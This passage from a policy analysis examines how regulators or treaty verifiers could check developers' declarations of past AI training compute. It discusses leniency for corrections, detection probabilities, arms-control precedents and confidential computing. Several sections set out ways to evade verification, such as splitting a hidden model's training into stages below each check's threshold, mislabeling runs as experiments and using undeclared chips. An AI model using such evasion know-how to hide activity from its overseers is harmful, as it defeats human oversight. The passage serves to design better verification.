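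The verifier then has to recalculate every balance that used the old figure. At 40% utilization, run K-2025-031 took about 1.4 million H100 chip-hours. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which had 876 million chip-hours, had recorded these as experiments. Correcting the record raises declared training from 90 million to 91.4 million and lowers experiments from 260 million to 258.6 million. The unexplained remainder stays at 15 million, because correcting a mislabeled job only moves chip-hours from one category to another.

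The effect on the list of models can be much larger. If the declaration described another model as a new one trained with 3e23 FLOP, but that model actually started from K-2025-031, its total rises to 2.3e24 FLOP. The totals for every model derived from it change too, as does the opening figure for each later year. The verifier should also review decisions it based on the old figures, such as permission for further training.

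A change like version 1.2 should trigger wider checks. The rules could call a change material if it adds a run large enough for a full entry, reveals a new site, moves a model across a legal threshold or alters a figure by more than its declared uncertainty. The verifier should use the cause of the omission to decide where to look next. Here it should sample other jobs labeled as experiments, especially long ones on many chips, and interview the people who chose the labels. It should also look beyond the weeks around the missing run. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents, which is sensible because an investigator who sees only that period can't tell whether there were incidents at other times.

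Version 1.1 takes much less work to check. The verifier only has to confirm the time-zone error in a few logs. If every small correction set off a full investigation, developers would stop reporting them.

### How lenient to be

The case for leniency is that a developer who expects punishment for admitting a mistake may hide it. But leniency does little unless the expected penalty for hiding is large. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the verifier will discover a missing run. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, so the expected fine would be at most €60 million. Under SB 53, the maximum fine is $1 million, so the expected fine would be at most $100,000. A large company might accept that risk to avoid the security duties and awkward questions that come with declaring another powerful model, even if correcting the declaration carried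 no penalty.

A generous policy can also reward developers for waiting. A developer could leave out several runs, watch which ones the verifier asks about, and then declare only those, claiming to have just discovered them. Syria amended its chemical weapons declaration repeatedly as inspectors raised questions. The penalty-free window should therefore end early for any run or site once the verifier asks about it, unless the developer can show that it had already begun correcting the declaration.

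The verifier can also withhold some of what it knows. Before the window opens, it could list the undeclared runs it has evidence of and give a hash of the list to a third party. Suppose the list has five runs, and the developer adds five runs during the window, only two of which are on the list. The developer has declared 40% of the runs the verifier knew about, which suggests that about 12 were missing from the original declaration and 7 still are. This is another capture-recapture estimate, so it will still miss runs hidden from everyone, but the secret list makes it risky for the developer to declare only the runs it guesses the verifier has found. Keeping the list secret also lets the verifier use a whistleblower's tip without immediately exposing the whistleblower.

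Competition authorities often give immunity to the first cartel member to confess. The same offer could work when a developer and its cloud provider both know about an omission, because each would worry that the other might report it first.

A developer that corrects a false declaration should be treated leniently, but it should not benefit from having made it. This matters most between states, which can't easily fine each other. Suppose a treaty forbids any model more capable than the best one declared on the start date, and a state later admits that it already had a stronger one. Raising the limit to that model's level would reward the state for hiding it and allow everyone else to build one like it. The better rule is to accept the correction, put the model under the treaty's controls and leave the limit unchanged.

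## Deciding whether the baseline is good enough

At some point the verifier has to stop investigating and decide whether to accept the declaration. By then it has results such as serial-number checks, compute balances, repeated training segments, test scores and interviews. It helps to sort these by question, because a strong result on one question doesn't make up for a weak result on another.

### The weakest of four subgoals

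Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals. They designed them mainly for current activity, but they also suit a record of the past.

| Subgoal | What it means for a baseline | Main evidence about the past |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate | Each run happened as described and produced the declared model | Checkpoints and training transcripts |
| Declared uses comply | The declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require, including any declared capabilities | New tests of preserved models |
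| Declared chips have no undeclared uses | The declared work accounts for the chips' time | Job logs, invoices and electricity records |
| No chips are undeclared | No other hardware could have trained a hidden model | Sales records, satellite images and intelligence |

A developer that wants to hide a run has to get past only one of these, and it will choose the one where the verifier is least likely to notice. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the chance of detection at the weakest subgoal as roughly the chance for the whole system. Suppose a verifier would catch a false description of a run 90% of the time, a false capability claim 80%, a hidden run on declared chips 70% and a hidden run on undeclared chips 20%. The average is 65%, but a developer that knew these odds would use undeclared chips and face only a 20% chance of being caught, even if the verifier raised the 90% to 99%.

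The rule is only approximate, because undeclared chips may be so expensive that a developer accepts a higher risk on its declared ones, and because the developer may not know which check is weakest. In verification between states, the weakest subgoal is probably the search for undeclared chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first. A national regulator can demand sales records and leases, so its weakest point may instead be checking runs that a company has labeled as experiments.

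It is also harder to back up one method with another when checking the past. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use equipment in or around the chips, and most of that equipment has to be in place while the chips are running. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these are. A first baseline has to rely mostly on these three and on whatever records survive.

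Small omissions can also add up. Suppose each check would miss up to 4e23 FLOP. A developer could train one model in three stages of 4e23 FLOP each, moving the model between stages. It could hide the first stage by exaggerating how inefficient a declared run was, the second by recording it as customer service, and the third by using undeclared chips. The model would then have had 1.2e24 FLOP of training without any check finding a discrepancy, more than the 1e24 that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow.

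The buffer that Baker and colleagues suggest for reporting thresholds can prevent this. Halving the 1e24 limit between declared and undeclared uses, then halving it again within each, gives 2.5e23 for each subgoal. Four omissions just below that size total less than 1e24. Splitting a run can also raise the developer's risk of being caught. If each of three pieces has an independent 20% chance of exposure, the verifier has a 49% chance of finding at least one.

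### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean result should change the verifier's mind:

P(omission | clean result) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the chance of a major omission before the checks, d is the chance that the checks would catch it, and f is the chance that they would wrongly flag an honest declaration.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers have left out something major, so p is 10%. If the checks catch 70% of omissions, they flag 70 of these developers and pass 30. If they raise false alarms 5% of the time, they also flag 45 of the 900 honest developers and pass 855. Of the 885 that pass, 30, or about 3.4%, have a major omission.

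If the checks catch only 20% of omissions, 80 of the 100 pass and the figure is 80 out of 935, or about 8.6%. After a lot of work, the verifier is hardly more confident than when it started. To get the figure down to 1%, the checks would have to catch about 91%.

The verifier should therefore use the lowest detection rate among the subgoals in this calculation, since an average would make a clean result look like stronger evidence than it is. It also has to define "major", because the same checks might catch a hidden 2e25 FLOP run 70% of the time but a 1e24 FLOP run only 20% of the time. The verifier should state the smallest omission its verdict covers.

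The starting figure of 10% is a judgment, and rivals will disagree about it. A state whose suspicion starts at 40% would still be at 17% after the same clean result from the stronger checks. A second round of checks would help only if it could catch what the first round missed.

Many alarms are false even with the stronger checks, where 70 of the 115 flagged developers (61%) have a real omission. With the weaker checks, only 20 of 65 do (31%), so most alarms are false. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of escalating responses, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. The verifier could then demand more intrusive checks in one area, a temporary pause in the use of some chips, or partial penalties. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds that both sides should agree on these steps in advance, and that the steps must end in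 a finding of either technical error or bad faith, because otherwise a cheater could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction.

### How much doubt is acceptable

The arithmetic can't determine whether 3.4% is low enough. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be:

highest acceptable chance of an omission = cost of rejecting an honest baseline ÷ (that cost + cost of accepting a false one)

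If accepting a false baseline is 20 times as bad as rejecting an honest one, the verifier should accept a baseline only if the probability that it is false is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. It would accept the 3.4% result and reject the 8.6% one. If the ratio is 5, the verifier should accept both, and if it is 50, the verifier should reject both. No experiment can measure that ratio, because it depends on what a government fears from a hidden model and what it would lose without an agreement.

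Harack and colleagues reach the same conclusion without the formula. They point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They say that if a foolproof system covered 80% of a state's computing hardware, whether the other 20% mattered would depend on the agreement's political purpose.

The dispute over banning nuclear tests shows how governments settle such questions. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban on underground tests needed on-site inspections. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

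Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which covers the test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton. As he presents her account, evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, and political actors then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. For example, a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. According to the bookseller Mighty Ape's summary of her book, Gallagher found that the end of the Cold War had not settled how much verification is appropriate.

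Technical work can still change minds. From 1982 to 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated how to verify two older treaties on nuclear explosions. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that technical arguments were open to political misuse in these talks. But the talks also produced new procedures and changed attitudes about whether the Soviet Union was complying.

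An AI baseline will face similar arguments, since someone can always describe another place to hide chips. The best protection is probably for the parties to set a written standard before anyone sees the results. It would state the smallest omission that matters, the required chance of detecting it, and what happens if the checks fall short. Daley also recommends that the parties first test the methods together, with agreed assumptions about how a party might cheat, disclosed funding and independent replication.

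### Why inspection can make a state less safe

More inspection could settle most questions about the baseline, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that more access often doesn't make both sides safer. An agreement has to reveal enough for one side to trust that the other is complying, without revealing so much that the first side gains a military advantage. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, there is no workable deal.

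Their model shows how much detection an agreement needs. When a state accepts no inspections, a deal can hold if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. S is the value the agreement creates, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the attempt. W is what the state gets once it has armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, k is the cost of arming, and δ is how much the state values the future.

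Suppose δ is about 1, λ is 10%, S is 10, W − V is 30 and k is 1. The expected gain from cheating is then 2, and the deal holds if the detection rate τ is at least 11%. If the agreement were worth only half as much, τ would have to be at least 33%. So a state can tolerate weaker verification if both sides benefit a lot from the agreement. But in the model, everyone finds out once a state has successfully armed, whereas a hidden AI model might stay secret. If monitoring were the only way to expose it, the required detection rate in the first example would rise to 20%.

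Inspections raise τ, but they can also help the inspecting side in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to be sure of Germany's inferiority. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which each side could count through espionage.

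A baseline makes this problem worse because it comes early. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, described the Cold War version of the dispute, in which the United States saw a promise to disarm as empty without assurance of control, while the Soviet Union saw verification without disarmament as close to espionage. A state that declares its data centers before anyone has accepted a limit gives its rivals a list of targets and gets only a promise in return. States could avoid this by exchanging declarations in stages, with some limits taking effect at each stage.

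Coe and Vaynman also disagree with Gallagher about the main obstacle. They think domestic politics is difficult mostly because each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. That seems right for rival states, but it explains less about a company declaring to its own government, where the regulator poses no military threat and the main risk is leaked trade secrets.

### Can technology reveal less?

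Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that these problems reinforce each other in AI. Fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage. AI speeds up this cycle because it can extract more from the same data. A rival could combine chip counts, outages and power use to work out how fast a state could expand its training, and later reanalyze the stored data with better tools.

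His example is an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, but the argument applies at least as strongly to a baseline, which covers several years at once. The mechanism he describes is plausible but unmeasured, and the talks of the 1980s show that negotiators can sometimes escape it.

The main reply is that verifiers may not need to see most of the secrets. Confidential computing is a set of security features in some chips that lets two parties load encrypted files, run only a program they have both approved, and receive a signed result. The developer supplies a model, the verifier supplies a secret test, and the signed result shows only whether the model passed.

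Such short answers protect the model well. Even 10,000 yes-or-no answers total about 1.25 kilobytes, while a checkpoint of the specimen model takes up about a terabyte. They protect much less against Daley's worry, because a few answers could reveal that a rival is short of chips.

The technology has had few realistic tests. Nvidia, Huawei and Google are among the companies that have built or announced versions of it. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations. The pilot shows that willing partners can use the technology, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions.

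Harack and colleagues set a higher goal, which is to let a developer keep its computing private from everyone else and still prove later, exactly and completely, what it did. They know of no system that achieves this, though they think existing hardware could come close. Their design uses a data center in neutral territory that both sides have inspected. For past runs, this design couldn't prove that the developer had supplied every checkpoint.

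*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that rival states are unlikely ever to trust the same complex chip. It says nuclear researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. It proposes running the same check on at least three separate computers, one trusted by the developer's side, one by the verifier's and one by a third party. No result leaves the building unless the computers agree. Arms-control researchers have built simpler devices on a similar principle, including one that analyzes radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. The AI version is still a working draft, and its unsolved problems include how to load data securely and how to raise an alarm safely when the computers disagree.

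A baseline also needs more human judgment than routine monitoring does. An inspector has to read incomplete logs, notice what is odd and ask about it, and can't erase what they have learned. Harack and colleagues suggest letting human assessors send out only a single yes-or-no answer for each judgment. That could work for checking whether a file meets a rule, but it would work poorly for investigating why three months of records are missing.

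### When the history can't be established

Sometimes the records are gone, or the access needed to check them would expose too much. The verifier then has several options, which it can combine.

| Option | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional acceptance | The missing evidence exists and should arrive by a known date | It can become permanent |
| Limits with a margin | The verifier can say how large a hidden run might be | Honest developers lose part of their allowance |
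| Intensive early monitoring | A hidden model would be useful only if someone used or trained it | It misses a model kept in storage |
| Rules that need no history | The main aim is warning of future runs | They can't limit what already exists |
| Refusal | The developer caused the gap and can still fix it | A state may leave, ending all access |

Provisional acceptance should expire automatically. Otherwise, the developer has little reason to finish the work, and the gaps can stay open for years, as Syria's did. A developer with sensitive records could submit hashes of them now and open the files later. As Harack and colleagues note, such a delay can ease fears about security, though it also gives a cheat more time.

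A verifier that is unsure about past training can leave a margin by setting a stricter limit on future training. Suppose a rule caps each model's total training at 1e25 FLOP, and the verifier can't rule out a hidden starting model trained with up to 4e24 FLOP. The verifier could then allow only 6e24 FLOP of further training. An honest developer would lose 40% of its allowance, so it would have a good reason to find its old records. If the possible hidden run were 2e25 FLOP, no margin would work, because the hidden model could already be over the cap.

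Early monitoring can gradually make up for a weak baseline. If a hidden model is in use and each month of close monitoring has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, two years without a detection would reduce the 8.6% doubt from the earlier example to about 2.7%. If the model is sitting unused on a disk, the verifier learns almost nothing from those two years. Monitoring should therefore be heaviest at the point where someone would start using such a model, for example by comparing the weights of each new release with its declared parent.

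Rules that don't require knowing a developer's past training runs, such as advance notice of large runs, are the easiest to agree on. But they are a poor substitute for a treaty that freezes capabilities, under which a hidden model keeps its value.

Refusing an incomplete baseline works better against a company than against a state. A regulator can withhold permission for new training until the company explains the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten propose shutting down a facility completely as a last resort if nobody can verify its use, but that affects only facilities the verifier knows about. If a state leaves the agreement, the verifier also loses access to the declared sites, so it should usually accept an honest but incomplete baseline with a margin and close monitoring. It should be much less willing to accept one if the developer destroyed its records after the duty to preserve them began,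 because that would show other developers that deleting evidence works.
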